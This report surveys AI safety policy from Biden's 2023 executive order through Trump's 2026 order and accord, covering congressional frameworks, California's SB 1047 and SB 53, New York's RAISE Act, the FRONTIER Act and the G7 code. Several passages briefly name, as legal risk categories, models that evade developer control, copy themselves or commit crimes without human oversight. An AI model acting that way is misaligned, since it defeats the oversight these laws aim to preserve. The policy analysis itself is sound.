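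The Washington Examiner obtained documents about an earlier link. In 2021 Matheny, then at the White House, hired Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy had given the think tank $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The documents are weak evidence about the order, since Matheny left the White House 16 months before Biden signed it. The newspaper links Buchanan most closely to a different policy, the restriction on chip exports to China. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule, and that Trump had also hired AI experts using the law under which Buchanan was hired.

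Officials who regulate a new technology need people who understand it, and many of those people have worked for its makers or taken money from its investors. The Washington Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Matheny had spoken publicly about AI-assisted weapons before the order, and he disclosed RAND's help before the signing. RAND's later work is also evidence against a campaign to frighten officials, because its trial of attack plans, published in January 2024, found no significant benefit from the models of the time.

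The available evidence suggests that RAND had a lot of influence, but not that a donor or an AI company dictated the text. Some important provisions, including the checks on cloud customers, came from elsewhere. Matheny's role at Anthropic was still a real conflict of interest, and officials could have eased suspicion by publishing the drafts they received from outsiders.

Cruz's remaining accusation, that the section on safety was a plan to control speech, has little support in the order's text. The compulsory reports concerned weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. The section came closest to regulating speech in its work on labelling AI-generated content.

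### Large companies and open models

Cruz also argued that the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies". Large companies can afford testing and reporting more easily than small rivals can.

Biden set the reporting thresholds so high that small rivals had almost nothing to report. A company would need about 29,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed to reach 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Biden also told agencies to promote competition and to stop dominant companies from using their control of chips, computing power and data against smaller ones.

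The accusation is more plausible as a prediction. Chips become cheaper, so a fixed threshold would have covered smaller companies over time unless the Commerce Department had raised it. Once companies file regular reports, a later government can also require more information from them.

People who build open-weight models worried that any rule requiring control over a model after its release would amount to a ban on open release. A developer that publishes its model's parameters cannot report how it protects them from theft, and it cannot withdraw the model if someone later finds a danger. Critics of openness replied that caution was needed precisely because a released model could not be withdrawn.

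Biden took neither side in the debate over open-weight models. The White House acknowledged "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" and asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back. In July 2024 the department advised the government to monitor the models for signs of danger but not to restrict them yet. That advice was reasonable, given how little uplift trials had found by then.

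### What agencies finished before the revocation

Agencies completed many of the studies but few of the binding rules. The Department of Homeland Security delivered its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI in April 2024. NIST reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Commerce Department proposed a rule on cloud customers in January 2024 and a rule requiring regular reports on large models and computing clusters that September. It had finished neither when Biden left office.

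Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The National Academies' study, published two months later, concluded that AI tools could help design simple biological molecules, such as toxins, but could not yet design a new virus.

The DNA policy outlived the order, at least on paper. The White House science office had published its screening standards in April 2024, and grant holders were due to start following them in spring 2025. In May 2025, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the standards. His order kept Biden's aim of "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening and the link to research grants. But the deadline passed in August 2025 without new standards, and the requirement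 had still not taken effect.

### Trump's order of June 2026

Trump returned to the subject with a new order, which Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes as a response to models such as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Trump's advisers disagreed about how far to go, with some fearing cyberattacks and others regulation, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Early drafts of the order gave the government 90 days to examine a model before release. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump postponed the signing in May after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, warned him that even voluntary checks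 would act as a licensing system. Sacks also feared that a later president could easily make them compulsory.

The final version allowed up to 30 days. Sacks called this a "game changer" because companies could fit the review into their other release preparations. He had attended official briefings on the order although he no longer held his post. Critics who thought RAND had too much influence over Biden's order have at least as much reason to object to his attendance.

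Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

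The rest of the order is mostly about defence. Federal agencies had to strengthen their own networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for security. A new clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Trump also told prosecutors to give priority to crimes in which people use AI to break into computers.

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
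|---|---|---|
| Dangers | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| How officials identify models | Training compute, until the Commerce Department set other criteria | Classified tests of cyber ability |
| What developers must do | Report plans, security and test results | Nothing; they may offer access for up to 30 days |
| Power to block a release | None | None; the text rules out compulsory licensing |
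| Synthetic DNA | Screening, through conditions on research grants | Not covered |
| Civil rights and work | Many provisions | Not covered |

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called Trump's order "a rehash" of proposals in Biden's (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). His criticism has some merit on cyber defence, since Biden had also ordered trials of AI tools for finding and fixing flaws in government software. The Congressional Research Service notes other similarities. But Trump's order lacks the compulsory reports in Biden's and does not mention biological weapons.

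Trump's method of identifying dangerous models is more accurate because it tests what a model can do instead of counting the operations used to train it. But it is less transparent, because any company could work out whether it had passed 10²⁶ operations, while only people with access to the classified tests know the NSA's threshold.

Biden imposed duties when the evidence of danger was weak. By the time Trump made his scheme voluntary, the evidence about cyberattacks had become strong, so the difference owes more to their views of regulation than to the facts about AI. The evidence also does not explain why Trump left out biology, since in 2026 Anthropic could no longer say with confidence that its newest models were well below the danger point.

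The day Trump signed the order, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, urged the government to extend the tests to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to models that speed up AI research. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, also reports their colleagues' concern that the government had given outside testers no role and that testers often struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allow.

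### A framework the public cannot read

Officials presented the detailed framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, but the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and remained so in mid-October.

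People briefed on the framework told reporters that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It also rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that companies the White House had not invited did not know what the framework contained.

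The exclusion addresses the old worry about banning open release, but it leaves open-weight models unreviewed. By AISI's measure, these models have been catching up with closed ones within months. If that continues, the government will review a new ability when it first appears in a closed model, but not when it becomes available to everyone in an open-weight model whose safeguards can be removed. Stricter rules for closed American models alone could also backfire. In August, a group of senators wrote to the White House that its unpredictable interventions were giving customers more reason to choose Chinese open-weight models (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

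The complaint about favouring large companies is stronger against Trump's framework than it was against Biden's 2023 order. Biden's thresholds were public, but only selected companies saw Trump's framework, and those companies may also help decide who gets early access to the best models. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would act as a "moat" against competitors.

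It is also unclear how voluntary the system is. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, asked officials to explain the standards and legal authority for such restrictions. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Companies have little choice about showing a model to officials if they expect to be ordered to withdraw it otherwise.

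### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump secured safety promises from AI companies, as Biden had in July 2023. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to stop the models from breaking into computer systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board would check the work.

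The White House's list therefore included biology again, but only as a promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it has no formal means of enforcement. It does require more outside scrutiny than the 2023 commitments, which included testing by independent experts but not a permanent auditor.

Third Way (2026), a Washington think tank, had complained in June that presidents kept creating and scrapping the rules for frontier AI "simply by the stroke of a pen". The accord is even easier to abandon than an executive order, because a company can leave it without any action by the president.

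The companies and the administration set the first deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year. The companies must have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

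## Bills in the US Congress and the states

Congress has passed none of the broad AI bills that its members proposed after the warnings of 2023. California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risk that share ideas with Biden's revoked order. In December 2026 members of Congress were still arguing over whether a national law should replace the state laws or add to them.

### Two bills on AI and biological weapons

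On 18 July 2023, a week before Amodei testified, Senators Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced two bills on AI and public health. Sen. Edward Markey's office (2023) cited growing warnings that AI might let malicious people design chemical or biological weapons "with limited technical knowledge". The bills would have directed the official in charge of emergency preparedness at the Department of Health and Human Services to assess the risks. The senators proposed no duties for AI companies.

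Several groups that work on biosecurity endorsed the risk assessment bill, but AIP's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) lists no action in Congress after the bill's introduction. Three months after that introduction, Biden's order gave the Department of Homeland Security a similar task, which removed much of the need for the bill.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

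Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the July hearing, published a much broader plan in September. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policies, would require companies to get a licence from an independent oversight body to develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get one, companies would have to manage risks, test models before release, control the quality of their data and report incidents, and the body could audit them.

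The senators also wanted to let people sue AI companies over privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms. Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, would not apply to AI.

Their plan does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, although biological weapons had been a central theme of their hearing. It names harms such as sexual deepfakes, images of child abuse and election interference, and its section on national security is about keeping AI technology from China, Russia and other adversaries. Testing before release would also have served Amodei's purposes, but the plan does not connect it to them. The plan also fits poorly with the distraction argument, because the two senators wrote mostly about present harms after spending an afternoon discussing catastrophic ones.

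Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023). The framework never became law.

### Schumer's forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted senators to learn about AI before they legislated. Between September and December 2023, he and three colleagues held nine closed forums with invited experts. The subjects ranged from jobs, elections and copyright to "doomsday scenarios" and national security (Fortune, 2023).

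The forum on extreme risks took place on 6 December. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer recalled the pause letter and asked whether AI could make it easier to create "a deadly novel pathogen" or surpass the smartest humans. He also asked his guests to stop comparing AI to electricity or bioweapons, because he thought most uses of AI were less dangerous than bioengineering.

*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Sen. Chuck Schumer's office, lists Bengio and Casagrande among the participants, along with the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk of losing control of AI, and a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sceptics also attended. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S.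 Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, called it misleading to claim that AI developers were playing God.

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer listed some points he thought everyone could agree on. The government should set guardrails against both immediate problems, such as bias and disinformation, and long-term ones. It should also support research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He did not mention pathogens again or say what the guardrails should be. The list was meant to satisfy both Bengio and Ng, and a more specific one would have been unlikely to do so.

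The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reports that they left most of the bill-writing to Senate committees.

### The Romney framework

A month earlier, Mitt Romney and three other senators had proposed the plan most influenced by fear of misuse. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Jack Reed's office, called it the first in Congress to deal only with extreme risks. It covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. The senators offered modest evidence, writing that experts believed advanced AI "could one day" help people develop such weapons.

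AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) sets out controls at three stages.

1. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would vet their customers and report big purchases.
2. Developers would notify an oversight body before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four dangers and protect the model from theft.
3. Before release, developers would need a licence, and the body could consider only whether the safeguards against the four dangers were sufficient.

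A low-risk model might be licensed for open release, and a riskier one only for use by vetted customers. The senators left open whether the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a committee of several agencies should run the system.

They took their compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order but left out his much lower one for biological models, a serious gap in a plan that put biological threats first. A model designed for bioengineering would have been covered only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. One trained with 10²⁴ operations would have been at ten times Biden's biological threshold but 1% of Romney's.

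MIRI objected to a different omission in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It praised the senators for addressing extreme risks but asked them to cover systems that escape control even when well-meaning people use them. The senators' plan would not have let an official refuse a licence because of that risk.

The group, now joined by Sen. Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, says the bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office could have stopped companies from deploying dangerous models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before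 that Congress ended and Romney retired, and it lapsed.

### Why the broad proposals failed

Congress rarely votes such bills down. They lapse when a two-year Congress ends, and nobody has to give a reason, so any account of why they failed is partly inference.

Competing priorities are the most visible obstacle to legislation. Schumer's forums covered so many subjects that a bill reflecting them all would have had to pass through many committees, each protective of its jurisdiction. That rivalry persists, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would intrude on their jurisdictions. Biden's order may also have made a law seem less urgent.

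Licensing was the hardest part to win support for, because companies would need official permission before releasing a product. Critics opposed even the voluntary checks of 2026 as licensing in disguise. Later federal bills that borrowed from the 2023 and 2024 plans left out licences for models.

Fear of losing ground to China strengthened the case against slowing down. At his forum, Schumer asked whether other countries would also slow down if the United States did. Romney's group promised to protect America's competitive edge, and by December 2024 the title of its bill included "Preserving American Dominance" and no reference to weapons.

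Lawmakers also had reason to doubt the evidence, because the RAND and OpenAI trials, published three months before Romney's framework, had found no significant uplift. But doubt cannot fully explain why Congress had not passed a licensing law, since it still had not done so in late 2026, when the evidence about cyberattacks was strong.

### California's vetoed bill

State legislators had fewer competing proposals to reconcile. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

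The bill addressed "critical harm" that a model "caused or materially enabled". Mass casualties from a CBRN weapon counted as critical harm. So did mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other harms of comparable severity.

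Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

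Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This was a fair point about biology, and it also applied to Romney's framework. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. That test makes sense for hiring software, but it works poorly for misuse because an attacker chooses where to use the system.

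### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which relies on disclosure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
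- by carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- by "evading the control" of its developer or user.

These are close to the three dangers in Biden's order, and the compute threshold is the same, at 10²⁶ operations. Trump had revoked the order eight months earlier, but California law now contains much of its definition of a dangerous model.

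The law has applied since January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. It does not require official approval before a model's release, and it omits the shutdown and audit duties of SB 1047.

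SB 53 excludes information that people can find in similar form elsewhere. To determine whether a model's answers about pathogens count under SB 53, a developer must therefore compare them with search engine results. Most of the 2023 studies did not include this comparison.

The cyber provision is narrower than the warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks. It covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but the intruders in Anthropic's espionage case made several important decisions themselves. A lawyer could argue that the definition excludes such an attack, however much damage it does. SB 1047 would also have covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure.

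New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined this as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a CBRN weapon or by a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

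Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, described it as "a limited bill that is focused on the most extreme risks" in Ars Technica's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. His examples of those risks were a bioweapon and an automated crime spree that costs billions of dollars.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to drop the ban on release and model the act on California's law. Starting in January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315.

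### AI in the defence bill

Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has happened through the NDAA, the defence bill that Congress passes every year, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). Members can attach a small AI provision to a bill that has to pass, without building a majority for AI regulation as such.

The final National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, from December 2025, required the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. It also set up a committee of senior defence officials to prepare for much more capable systems, and it included a section on biological data for AI, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. These provisions mostly apply to the armed forces and intelligence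 agencies, and do not regulate private developers' releases.

A Senate committee's draft of the next bill addresses the biological warning more directly. According to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026), Section 1654 would require the defence secretary to write a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, and would bar the department from buying models that were inconsistent with it. Developers who want military contracts would have a reason to comply, but others could ignore the framework. Biden's DNA policy relied on research grants in much the same way. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on the final text.

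Mandatory screening of DNA orders might be easier to pass than limits on AI models. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes a rare combination of support from both parties and from the industry that would have to do the screening, but lists gridlock in Congress among the obstacles.

### Attempts to override state laws

While Congress failed to agree on rules, Republican leaders and the Trump administration tried to stop states from making their own. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republicans later dropped a similar provision from the defence bill.

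Trump then turned to executive power, signing an order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the White House followed in March 2026 with a plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already displaced some state rules. None of these was a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argued that neither the president nor the commission could cancel state law.

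Technology companies say they cannot follow 50 sets of rules. Their trade group, CCIA, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Most of that sum is extra tax revenue from the faster adoption of AI that CCIA assumed.

The complaint has some merit for AI law in general, but it is weak for catastrophic risk, because New York's legislators agreed to follow California to keep the rules similar.

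### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It included duties for frontier developers and a three-year restriction on state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to the restriction, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as quoted in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

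The two representatives introduced a narrower bill in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as SB 53 does, but includes help with a "cyber weapon" as well as with CBRN weapons. This addition covers a model that assists a human attacker, which closes much of the gap in California's law.

| | Harm covered | Help with weapons | Power over release |
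|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or a model's own crimes | CBRN; instructions for cyberattacks | Ban if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | CBRN | None |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | CBRN | Ban if the risk is unreasonable |
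| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | As in SB 53 | CBRN and cyber | Emergency orders |

The duties grow with a company's size. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also hire a government-licensed verification organisation, which would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be very hard to judge for biology because the evidence of uplift is so uncertain.

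If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the developer could challenge either in court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. The bill would give such restrictions a clear legal basis, which senators had asked about in Anthropic's case.

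The July text would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. Its targets were SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's bill. In November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws.

Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version of the bill would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. In 2023, concern about such systems came up mainly in the debate about human extinction. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

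She will have more allies in January 2027, when Democrats take over both houses with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. House members from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety. But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support this one. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

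## The G7 code of conduct

On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order, G7 leaders endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Weapons and cyberattacks come first in the code's list of risks to test for.

### From the Hiroshima summit to the code

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. At the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders started ministerial talks on generative AI, called the Hiroshima AI Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich countries on policy, and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments, were to help. The topics included disinformation and responsible use, according to RepublicAsia's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative AI*.

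The talks produced eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct that sets out the same eleven points in more detail. In their statement of 30 October, the G7 (2023) leaders called on developers to commit to the code and told their ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year. The ministers endorsed the framework on 1 December. According to the European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), it has four parts: an analysis of risks and opportunities, the principles, the code, and joint projects on tools and good practice.

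### The risks in the code

The analysis of risks came from the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), published on 7 September. The OECD had sent the G7 governments a questionnaire, and the results reflect their views in the first half of the year.

The code's first action is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks, and it lists seven kinds that developers should consider when they test their systems:

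1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
2. offensive cyber abilities
3. risks to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
4. models that copy themselves or train other models
5. risks to society and individuals, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
6. threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
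7. a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity.

For disinformation, intellectual property and privacy, most of the code's measures are outside this list.

| Risk | Place in the code's list of risks to test for | Other measures in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Sixth | Watermarks, research |
| Intellectual property | Not listed | Safeguards for copyrighted content, research |
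| Privacy | Fifth and sixth | Published privacy policies, safeguards for personal data, research |
| CBRN weapons | First | None that names them |
| Cyberattacks using AI | Second | None that names them |
| Models that copy themselves | Fourth | None that names them |

The code does not rank the seven risks, so their order in the list proves little. Testing before release also suits some risks better than others. A developer can check in a secure laboratory whether a model can find software flaws, but the spread of disinformation depends largely on who uses the model and where they publish its output.

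The items on weapons and self-copying most likely came from promises that seven American companies had made at the White House in July. One of the seven, Inflection AI, said in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on those promises and would extend them beyond the United States. The companies had already agreed to test for biological and cyber dangers, so the G7 could include these risks without asking the biggest American developers for much more.

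The code mentions neither extinction nor loss of control, and the largest disaster it describes would affect "an entire city" or community. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, read too much into the code when it called the wording on weapons and self-copying a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence. The item on self-copying does reflect a concern about models that act beyond their operators' control, but governments can ask developers to test for self-copying without expecting it to happen.

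### What developers should do

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models and generative AI. These developers may be companies, universities, charities or public bodies. The code has no compute threshold or other test of which systems count as the most advanced, so each developer decides whether it applies.

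Under the code, developers should use both their own testers and independent outsiders, with methods such as red-teaming. They should test in secure conditions at several stages, especially before release, and keep records. On weapons, they should examine how a system could "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors", an effect known as uplift.

The code does not require developers to compare a model with search engines or other existing tools, or set a result at which a model fails. One developer could have three experts ask its model 20 questions about pathogens, another could run an eight-week laboratory trial with a control group, and both could say they had followed the code. Developers also need to give attention to the seven risks only "as appropriate", so a third could decide that biology was not relevant to its model and skip the test.

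The cyber item includes a caveat that the ability to find flaws can help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system". A developer may therefore release a model that is good at hacking if it considers the defensive benefits large enough. Anthropic later faced this choice with Mythos Preview and gave the model to selected defenders first.

Several other actions also concern misuse. Developers should watch for misuse after release, publish the red-teaming results they used to decide whether a model was ready, and share information about dangerous abilities with one another and with governments. They should also guard a model's parameters against theft and "unsanctioned release". The word "unsanctioned" allows for open-weight models, because a developer that chooses to publish its parameters has sanctioned their release.

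The introduction goes further than the eleven actions, telling organisations not to develop or deploy systems that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and security. Read literally, this would rule out releasing a model that gave real help with biological weapons. But the developer decides whether a risk is substantial, and no inspector checks that judgement.

Developers do not have to sign the code, and those that ignore it face no fine, ban or loss of licence. Its only enforcement provision is a promise by the governments to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms" with the OECD and others. A company that publicly endorsed the code and then broke it could be embarrassed, and in some countries might be accused of misleading its customers.

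### Why the code was voluntary

The G7 has no parliament, court or regulator, so its members would have needed a treaty or matching national laws to bind companies. Neither was realistic in the five months between the summit and the code, especially because the members disagreed about what the rules should be.

The EU was negotiating a binding AI Act, but its legislators had not agreed on how to treat foundation models. Biden was relying on existing presidential powers to require reports from the largest developers. Sunak had just said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Japan, which chaired the talks, relied mainly on guidelines for companies. A binding code would have forced several of these governments to change course, or the EU to accept weaker rules while it was still writing its own.

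The text accommodates all of them by saying that different jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" and asking developers to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The EU could treat the code as a stopgap until its law was ready, and a government that did not want a law could treat it as sufficient. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, nevertheless describes the package as a promising sign of international alignment.

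The G7 governments disagreed about whether to regulate AI, but they agreed on a list of dangers that developers should test for, partly because the list was not binding. Similar wording later appeared in EU rules.

### The OECD's reporting framework

The promised monitoring began on 7 February 2025, when the OECD launched a questionnaire it had tested with 20 organisations in ten countries. The G7 had asked the OECD in 2024, under Italy's presidency, to find ways to monitor voluntary use of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

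The questionnaire follows the code's eleven actions and asks organisations to describe their practices, for example in assessing risks and reporting incidents. The OECD publishes these self-reported answers. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that being listed by the OECD is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

Thirteen companies had committed to take part by the launch, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese firms. The OECD published the first 19 reports that April, and the first round eventually produced 25. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, from the French trade press, described this as a modest total for a G7-backed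 project.

The answers were also hard to compare. Perset and Fialho Esposito, who examined 20 of the reports for the OECD in 2025, called their findings preliminary. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's publication, lists improvements for later rounds, including tighter guidance on open-ended questions and more openness about audits, so that readers can tell what a company has done from what it intends to do. These recommendations suggest that many answers were imprecise.

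Vague answers are a particular problem when they concern dangerous abilities. A company can truthfully write that it red-teams its models for biological risks without saying which model it tested, who tested it, or whether the model helped the testers more than a search engine did. For such results, readers have to turn to the safety reports that some companies publish with each model, or to tests by outsiders such as AISI.

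The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026. It has simpler forms, more questions with fixed answers, and separate questions for those who develop models, build applications or use AI. Fixed answers make reports easier to compare, but they leave companies less room to explain how they tested for a danger and what they found.

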